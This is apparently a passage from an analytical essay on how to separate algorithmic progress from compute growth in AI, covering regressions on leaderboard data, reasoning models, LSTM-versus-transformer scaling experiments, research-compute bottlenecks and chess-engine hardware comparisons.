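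Developer effects can also hide progress. Suppose a new company enters in 2024 with methods that need a tenth of the usual compute, while every existing company's methods stay the same. The best available methods have improved tenfold, but the period effect is zero because no company has improved on its own earlier models. The whole gain appears in the newcomer's developer effect. If an existing company improves faster than the others, its extra gain ends up mostly in the error term, because its developer effect is fixed for the whole sample.

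Mertens and colleagues estimate separate effects for ten major developers and sort the other developers, who are the majority, into three groups by their models' average training compute. The group effects then absorb part of the difference between low-compute and high-compute developers, so that part no longer helps to estimate b.

The dates are also a problem. Most of the data come from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, where 770 of the entries are versions of only 211 base models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a 2023 model and uploads the result in 2025 adds an entry with a 2025 date and essentially the compute of the 2023 model. This makes the later period look more efficient if the fine-tuning works well, and worse than it was if the fine-tuning does little, because the model was pre-trained with older methods. The period effect for such models therefore reflects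 what people did with existing base models more than progress in training new ones.

### The best model and the smallest adequate one

Mertens and colleagues use their regression to explain two changes. One is the rise in the best score, from Llama 2 70B at 30% to GPT-4.5 at 85%. The other is the fall in the compute that major developers needed to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. (The scores allow for guessing.)

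| Contribution, in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, which is possible only because the effect of the individual model falls by 1.3 log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. By the published coefficients, Llama 2 70B scores 0.87 log-odds better than the regression predicts for a Meta model of its date and compute, while GPT-4.5 scores 0.47 worse than it predicts for an OpenAI model of its date and compute. Much of this difference probably arises because the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is too high. Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 operations, an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and warn that such figures are very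 uncertain.

Two other sources suggest a much lower figure. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more compute than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend. That puts GPT-4 at around 10²⁵. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be around 10²⁶, or one fortieth of the estimate in the regression. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, compute would contribute about 1.7 log-odds and the −1.3 would shrink to almost zero. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would account for only two thirds of the improvement.

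Leaving out all the models with LifeArchitect.ai estimates gives a similar picture. The best model is then DeepSeek V3, at 73%, and compute contributes 1.5 log-odds. The two scores imply a total rise of 1.8, so compute accounts for about four fifths of it. (The paper's table prints a total of 2.5 for this comparison, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of its parts.)

The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, is a share of the level of a model's score, not of the rise since 2023, so it depends on the starting point chosen for compute. The published coefficients reproduce the paper's shares, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, if compute is measured from about 10¹⁸ operations. Starting from 10²⁰ would give 69% and 85%.

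For the low threshold, required compute fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations, or 50-fold. In the regression, about half of this comes from shared progress and half from switching from Google to Nvidia. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 operations correspond to only about 100 billion tokens, which is very little text to learn a language from, so the figure seems to cover only the retraining. Including the larger model's training would make the fall much smaller and might eliminate it.

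Mertens and colleagues find an 8,000-fold fall when they include small developers. Such a figure can grow without any progress, because people publish more models. The smallest model to pass a threshold is the most efficient one available, and the best of a hundred models is usually better than the best of ten. If efficiency varies as widely as the 41-fold gap implies and follows a normal distribution, going from ten models to a hundred lowers the minimum about 4-fold even if nobody's methods change.

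### Compute at answer time

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use much more compute per answer than earlier models did. Training compute does not include this extra compute. Because developers began to release these models in late 2024, a regression on training compute and year attributes much of the resulting performance gain to the year rather than to compute.

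Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, out of their main sample for this reason. Adding them back does not change how the regression divides up the variation in scores, which is unsurprising because there are only ten of them against 809 other models. With them included, progress at the frontier appears to depend less on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The main results therefore describe how non-reasoning language models improved up to early 2025, and may be a poor guide to later progress.

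GPT-5 shows how the basic regression can go wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, and still got a better model. A regression on training compute and year can attribute that improvement only to the year or the error term.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The new reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance, although Epoch AI stresses that this number is rough and varies with the benchmark. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. With a compute coefficient of 0.79, that saving corresponds to a gain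 of about 0.76 log-odds, slightly more than the total shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found over their sample.

This is a real advance in algorithms, not just hidden compute, though some of the gain comes from using more compute on every answer. The saving is also unlikely to recur each year. Scaling up post-training took little compute because developers had done so little of it before, and Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that its rapid growth could not last much more than another year. A trend fitted through these models would project a one-off change indefinitely.

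Answer-time compute can improve a model without further training. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from standard pre-training datasets while answering questions. On MMLU, this had the same effect as about five times more pre-training compute. Using more compute to work through the retrieved passages raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 10 percentage points. If a company added such a system to an old model without changing the network, and entered it on a leaderboard a year later, the regression would count the gain as a year of algorithmic progress.

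The obvious remedy is to add compute per answer to the regression, but developers rarely publish that data. Mertens and colleagues think a proper analysis of reasoning models has to wait for it. Many models can also use different amounts of compute on the same question, and their scores vary with the amount, so the researcher has to choose a compute level for each of these models before estimating anything.

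The compute measure also omits compute used before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to training released models or running them. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Developers find better methods through these experiments, so part of the year coefficient results from more compute and might shrink if companies could no longer afford as many experiments.

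The year coefficient also absorbs changes in which models developers release. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although compute for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. If developers release large models only when they perform well, the data will exclude the disappointing ones. As competition raises the standard for release, published models will improve at any given level of compute, even without any improvement in the full set of models that developers train.

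### Engineering that appears as compute growth

The opposite error is also possible, because some software progress shows up as more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives the example of a company whose training runs use 60% of the theoretical speed of its chips. When the company buys more chips, the figure drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring the figure back to 60%.

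Suppose the company doubled its number of chips and its operations per day also doubled, but would have grown only 1.33-fold without the engineers. Measured in logarithms, the engineers account for 58% of the growth in compute. An outsider sees only that the company has twice the chips and uses them as efficiently as before, and so attributes all of the growth to hardware.

A company with better engineers can get more compute from the same budget, so it is a mistake to attribute all growth in compute to growth in spending and chips. This does not bias the compute coefficient, since an operation has the same effect on performance however the company obtained it.

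The same work can also be counted twice. If a researcher credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and multiplies it by the twofold growth in compute, the result is a threefold gain. But the company has only twice the compute, and that doubling already includes the engineers' work. According to the essay, something like this may inflate a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is worth about 4-fold a year. Amodei's description includes ways to run a model more efficiently on its hardware. Including them is reasonable for measuring cost, but the result should not then be multiplied by growth in operations. This explanation is a conjecture, and the essay acknowledges that its author has no experience of training language models.

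The essay applies the same distinction to nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. The author guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software tuned to the hardware by 2.5 and better data by 8.

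Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Under these guesses, that number fell 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, and better data accounted for more than half of the fall on a log scale.

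## Algorithmic gains that depend on compute

The basic regression also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute in small and large training runs, and that algorithms would have improved just as fast if developers had had less compute. Experiments on language models contradict the first assumption for at least one very important algorithm, while the second is harder to test. In this section, "compute" means training compute unless the text refers to the compute researchers use for experiments.

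### An interaction between compute and the year

The simplest way to drop the first assumption is to add a term that multiplies compute by the year:

p = a + b·c + g·t + h·c·t + error.

A tenfold increase in compute adds b + h·t to performance, so the compute coefficient changes from year to year. Each additional year adds g + h·c, which is larger for models trained with more compute if h is positive.

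Suppose b = 1, g = 0.2 and h = 0.1, with performance in log-odds and both c and t starting at zero. If compute grows fourfold a year, c reaches 3 after five years and performance has risen by 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. The 3 comes from using more compute with the old algorithms, and the 1 from using the new algorithms with the old compute. The remaining 1.5 appears only when a developer has both the new algorithms and the extra compute. Compute's share of the total gain is 55% if it is added first and 82% if it is added last. The Shapley rule divides the 1.5 equally, which gives compute a 68% share, but the data provide no reason to prefer an equal division.

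The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how much compute a model uses. In this example, five years of better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 for a model with the original compute and by a factor of about 300 for a model with a thousand times more.

Estimating h from published models is hard. If every model follows the trend in compute, c is 0.6·t and the interaction term becomes 0.06·t², which cannot be distinguished from steadily accelerating progress. The estimate also depends on the units of performance. In the logarithmic ImageNet regression, better algorithms save the same factor of compute at every scale, and ten times more compute always removes the same fraction of the errors. That fraction amounts to fewer percentage points as networks improve, so a regression on the plain error rate would show a shrinking compute coefficient, which a researcher could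 mistake for a scale-dependent gain.

Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the compute coefficient for language models. But their sample starts in late 2022, when nearly every language model was already a transformer, so they could not have detected a change caused by the invention of the transformer.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for that change experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find which innovations account for the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for the decade or so to 2023.

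The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers undo one innovation at a time and measure how much more compute the network then needs. The network was a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving a normalization step from after each layer's main computation to before it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer training algorithm, AdamW, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with the older stochastic gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Most of the other reductions were smaller.

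These savings do not multiply. When the researchers undid four innovations at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold they would expect from multiplying the individual results. They suspect that an old component works worse inside a modern network than it did alongside the components of its own time. If so, anyone who multiplies published gains will overestimate total progress.

Compared with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, the total saving was 7.9-fold. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raised this to 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

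Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a line to each type. With loss measured above an irreducible level of 1.9, the logarithm of the loss fell by 0.067 for each tenfold increase in compute for LSTMs and by 0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer changed the compute coefficient. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold per tenfold increase in compute. A transformer with 2017 components had a slope of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the slope.

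A second scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 fit implies that the model should be 2.8 times larger and trained on 3.5 times more text. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the two rules, the compute saving from the newer rule is only about 20% at 10²⁰ operations but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a 2023 training run.

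At that larger scale, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Including the better rule and a factor of 2.6 for scale-independent innovations, the total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about 80% of the 22,000-fold estimate, leaving a 6.5-fold gap. The total excludes savings from better data and tokens. If the 3-fold and 1.6-fold savings for these in the small-scale tally also hold for large models, the gap shrinks to about 1.4-fold.

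The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the experiments stopped at roughly 10¹⁷ operations and the 3,360 is an extrapolation over five further powers of ten. When the researchers held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also point out that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the target of 22,000 is itself uncertain, and 2.1-fold a year was already within Ho and colleagues' interval.

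The evidence that small models gained much less is stronger, because it needs less extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period. They compare this with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Scale dependence can also produce apparent progress without any new invention. If mixture-of-experts transformers of one design are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A regression that includes early LSTMs and late transformers but has only one compute coefficient will attribute part of the widening gap between them to the year. The year coefficient can then look like evidence of a steady stream of new algorithms,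 even though most of the gain came from one.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 21,400 along the path that compute actually followed, but by a factor of only 155 at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. On a logarithmic scale, about half the saving therefore depended on growing compute. Equally, the same growth in compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

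### Other innovations at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale. They tested this by training small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took by the number the new version needed to reach the same loss, so a value below 1 means the innovation wasted compute.

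| Innovation | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

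The first two innovations looked better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent innovations fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they seem to depend on scale too, in the opposite direction. This is uncertain, because two sizes so close together cannot establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training long before the models had finished learning, which may have affected one size more than the other. The two values just below 1 in the last column are also inconsistent with the paper's own definition. Both of those models ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1.

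Sanderson and colleagues argue that the most valuable innovations are compute-dependent, but they base this claim mostly on published results. They estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, compared with 1.7-fold each from rotary encoding and layer normalization. The 11-fold estimate comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

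Studies disagree on whether the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant and at most twofold. Forethought cites two other studies in which it grows with compute, one with a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and one with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. If either is right, more of the past decade's progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering training data helps small runs but can harm sufficiently large ones. A single interaction coefficient would average over all of these effects.

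### Compute as a cause of better algorithms

Even if every algorithm saved the same factor at all scales, developers might still need compute to discover it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how more compute lets researchers run more experiments to check their ideas. Compute then affects performance in two ways:

compute → performance

compute → experiments → better algorithms → performance

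The direct effect of compute is what one developer gains by training a larger model with today's algorithms. The total effect is what the whole field gains when everyone has more compute, including the algorithms that researchers discover with it. A company planning its next model mainly needs to know the direct effect, while someone estimating how good AI would be if the world had built fewer chips needs to know the total effect.

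A time-trend control removes much of the indirect effect from the compute coefficient. Let Q be the quality of the field's algorithms, measured so that an increase of 1 is worth ten times more compute, and let R be the base-10 logarithm of the field's research compute. Suppose that

p = a + b·(c + Q) + error, with Q = r·t + f·R.

Here r is the progress that would happen anyway and f is the gain in Q from ten times more research compute. If R grows by m a year, Q grows by r + f·m, and the regression gives a year coefficient of

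g = b·(r + f·m).

The compute coefficient is still b, the direct effect. The total effect of ten times more compute for everyone, in both training and research, is b·(1 + f). In fit A, b = 1, g = 0.4 and m = 0.6. If f is one third, half of the year coefficient comes from growing research compute, and the total effect is 1.33. Leaving out the year does not recover this total. If training compute also grows by 0.6 a year along a steady trend, the compute coefficient becomes 1.67, which includes all algorithmic progress, even the half that would have happened anyway.

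The regression cannot estimate f, because setting f to zero and r to 0.4 gives the same fit as setting f to two thirds and r to zero. Evidence about f has to come from studying how researchers find better algorithms.

Scale-dependent gains make a positive f more plausible. A researcher who tested sparse attention only in the 50-million-parameter model would have abandoned it. Forethought argues that at larger scales, even a poorly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Compute therefore makes such innovations easier to notice as well as more useful.

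### How much compute innovations have used

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations in the experiments described in its original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware where possible.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the published experiments |
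|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ |

Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips account for only part of that growth. Only one of the ten such innovations from before 2022 in Barnett's list used more than 3 × 10²¹ operations, while seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²².

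This growth does not prove that newer ideas need more compute. Researchers with larger budgets may simply run larger experiments, and the number of operations in Barnett's data rises with the speed of available hardware. He also notes that researchers with less compute would probably have used smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier.

There is a good case that algorithmic progress can require little compute. The team that invented the transformer used one machine with eight graphics processors, and all the experiments in its paper together took about one twenty-thousandth of the compute needed to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible compute in total, although some needed many chips for short tests. Barnett calculates that about half would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight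 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the number of operations it took to train GPT-2. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he expects them to matter more if experiments keep growing.

Counting innovations gives a minor refinement as much weight as the transformer. Weighting them by their gains arguably strengthens the case that past algorithmic progress required little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured compute saving on a log scale, and the experiments behind the transformer were among the least compute-intensive on Barnett's list. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues required more than 2,000 times as much compute as those experiments.

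On the other hand, published experiments do not include failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, or later tests at larger scales. These omissions could be very large. If a laboratory tries fifty ideas for every one it publishes, each success takes far more compute than its paper reports. Barnett also had to leave out innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

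### Can researchers replace compute?

A shortage of compute will slow algorithmic progress only a little if skilled researchers can make up for fewer experiments by designing them better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can do this, because the answer affects whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, research compute and labour determine how fast algorithms improve, so discoveries accumulate over time. This is more realistic than the equation for Q above, in which research compute directly sets the level of quality.

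The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits useful research effort however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu infer σ from companies' spending decisions, because a cost-minimizing company increases its compute per researcher by σ% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

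| | Basic version | Frontier-experiment version |
|---|---|---|
| Research input besides labour | Compute | Number of experiments near the size of the largest models |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Implication | Strong substitutes | Nearly perfect complements |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Whitfill and Wu also report larger ones, but even with those, each estimate is clearly on its own side of 1. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, so they interpret the second estimate as roughly zero.)

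The answer depends on how the research input is measured, because its price falls under one measure and rises under the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without those experiments.

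The second result has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, as they acknowledge, and it also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. The control then fully explains the part of the outcome that comes from compute, and the estimate of σ reflects only how the number of employees moved with prices at a given level of training compute. The R² of 0.98 is therefore little evidence that this version is right.

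The first result is doubtful for a different reason. If the basic version were correct, adding training compute as a control should not have changed the coefficient on prices, but the coefficient fell from 2.58 to about zero. Wages, chip prices and training compute all changed together over the decade, and 27 observations from four companies are too few to separate their effects reliably. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their work for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experimental compute as a potential bottleneck.

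### The whole field at once

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, avoid estimating the role of individual algorithms. They relate the output of the whole field to its stock of computing hardware, K, and its number of researchers, L:

Y = A·K^0.20·L^0.80.

Y can be papers, patents or benchmark performance, and A is productivity. Like Solow, Douglas and Verstyuk derived the compute elasticity of 0.20 from income shares rather than by fitting trends. They used the 80% of value added that US research and development organisations pay to their employees. With researchers and productivity held fixed, ten times as much hardware multiplies output by 10^0.20, or about 1.6. This elasticity is closer to a total effect than the coefficient in the basic regression, because the hardware can contribute to research as well as to the final training run.

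At an elasticity of 0.20, five doublings of computing resources produce one doubling of output if the number of researchers and their productivity stay the same. Only with that assumption can the equation explain why papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. Growth in L should have a large effect on output, since its exponent is four times the exponent on computing resources.

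Benchmarks fit less well, because the researchers' index of the best results on thousands of benchmarks grew faster than predicted, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suspect that hardware for AI grew faster than their data on the whole computing sector suggest, and Nvidia's revenue did rise from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. A higher elasticity would also explain the faster growth. The equation's form fixes the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, so using it means assuming an answer to the question Whitfill and Wu were trying to settle.

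## Experiments that change one factor and hold the other fixed

Whitfill and Wu could not determine whether researchers can substitute for compute, because wages, chip prices and training compute all changed together. Any estimate from historical records can have the same problem. An experimenter can avoid it by holding the algorithm, the machine or the performance fixed, which removes the need to use the calendar year as a proxy for the quality of the algorithms. In this section, compute means training compute, except in chess, where it means the computation a program does to choose its moves.

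### The same accuracy with successive networks

Hernandez and Brown fixed the performance. They trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the present wave of interest in neural networks, and took its accuracy as their target: the right label had to be among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to get there. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. (Its developers supplied the figures for that network.)

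Part of the saving came from training for fewer epochs (complete passes through the training photographs), and part from using fewer operations in each epoch.

| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | 0.38 (an increase) | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
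| EfficientNet-b0 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

The experiment measures the ratio g/b from the basic regression directly, without estimating g or b separately. A 44-fold fall in the compute needed over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Developers' choices of compute cannot bias the result in the usual way, because the researchers measure how much compute each design needs.

At this rate, the compute needed halves every 16 months. The 2020 ImageNet regression implies faster progress. If three years of better algorithms are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every 36 × log₁₀ 2 = 10.8 months, or every 9.9 months with the unrounded figure of 2.75 years.

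The two figures are only loosely comparable. The regression used compute per network pass, which does not fall when a network learns in fewer epochs, and most of EfficientNet's reduction in training compute came from needing fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at compute per pass and found that the amount needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months. For ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, it halved every 13 months. These results close part of the gap. The regression also averages over networks of every accuracy, while Hernandez and Brown follow only the most efficient network to date at one accuracy. In any case, 16 months is within the regression's margin of error.

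The experiment's result also depends on details of training. At first, many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, although final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

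Epoch AI objects that the measured pace of algorithmic progress depends on the accuracy target. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. But they may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute, in which case algorithms seem to explain almost everything. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of target can change the measured pace by around a factor of ten. For example, VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet for every accuracy AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher, so it counts as progress only if the target is above AlexNet's final accuracy.

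Hernandez and Brown had the same worry, so they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. The compute needed fell tenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months, and they were surprised that this was so close to the earlier figure of 16 months. This only partly answers the objection, because they started from ResNet-50 and did not ask how much compute an older design would have needed. They accept that their method leaves out the progress that first makes a level of performance possible. They suggest that scaling up an early game-playing network to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute.

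This makes the 44-fold figure a poor guide to the frontier. It is based on reaching an accuracy that the best networks passed long ago, in training runs too small for most scale-dependent gains to matter. The pace also varies between tasks. In translation, the transformer matched a network from only three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

### One algorithm at several sizes

The opposite experiment keeps the algorithm fixed and varies the compute. Researchers choose one design, train it at many sizes and on different amounts of text, and fit a curve to the losses. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law comes from such runs. Every run has the same algorithm quality, so the slope k in the formula for selection bias is zero and the estimate of b is free of that bias. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to data from those runs and got a data exponent of 0.37. Because the runs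 avoid selection bias, this result made the 0.04 from published models look suspicious.

Knowing b also solves the collinearity problem. The laboratory whose compute grew fourfold a year could establish only that 0.6·b + g = 1.0. If it retrains its latest model at smaller sizes and finds that b is 1, then g must be 0.4, so fit A is right and fit B is wrong. Two extra runs, one with a hundredth of the latest model's compute and another with a thousandth, add only about 1% to the total compute.

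But this b is specific to one algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found different slopes for LSTMs and transformers, so a laboratory that switched between them has two values of b to choose from. The gain that requires both the transformer and the extra compute counts as algorithmic progress if the laboratory uses the LSTM's b, and as an effect of compute if it uses the transformer's.

Deciding what counts as the same algorithm also takes judgement. Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's team ran controlled experiments and arrived at different rules for dividing extra compute between model size and training text. Two researchers who scaled up the same network, each following a different one of these rules, would measure different values of b.

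Training settings raise a similar difficulty. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a learning-rate schedule that was chosen for a 45-minute run. The run now takes five minutes, so it ends while the learning rate is still rising towards its peak. If experimenters keep settings that suit only one size, their estimate of b will partly reflect how badly those settings suit the other sizes.

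Researchers can apply results from controlled runs to frontier models only by extrapolating, but this can still be useful. Hernandez and Brown point out that when an old algorithm would cost too much to run at the scale needed to match a new one, researchers can extend its scaling law to estimate how much compute it would need. The estimate will be wrong if the scaling law stops holding beyond the largest run.

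### Old and new chess programs on old and new machines

Researchers can vary both compute and algorithms by running old and new programs on old and new machines. In the following invented ratings, the new machine is a thousand times faster than the old one.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 3000 |
| New program | 2800 | 3700 |

The historical record contains only the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one. It shows a gain of 1,300 Elo points and nothing about how to divide it. The other two cells supply the missing information. With the old program, the new machine adds 600 points, or 200 for each tenfold increase in speed. On the old machine, the new program adds 400. The remaining 300 points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine:

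3700 − 3000 − 2800 + 2400 = 300.

This is the interaction between compute and algorithms, which is hard to estimate with regressions on historical data. Here four ratings are enough to estimate it, and none of them depends on a time trend.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* fills in one of these cells, new software on old hardware, using real chess programs. Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The modern program Stockfish reaches the same level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Hippke concludes that the improvement in chess algorithms is equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more compute, or ten years of hardware progress.

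Results for old chess programs on new machines are harder to find. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke searched a large rating list, but it included a 1997 version of Fritz only on an old machine, so a special test was necessary. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite evidence that old programs play much better on modern hardware.

The results depend heavily on which programs and machines are compared. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship with a recent champion version of Stockfish, each on its own competition hardware, since Fritz's developers had presumably made good use of the machine they had. It also warns against comparing a very expensive old machine with a cheap new one. Comparisons with Deep Blue have this problem, because they mix progress with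 differences in budget. Hippke adds that chess programs based on neural networks are less suited to slow machines than classical ones, so the result for a new program on an old machine depends on which new program is used.

Fichte and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2020 for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Performance had risen about 2.5-fold since 2000. Software and hardware contributed roughly equally, though software contributed slightly more, since new solvers on old machines beat old solvers on new machines.

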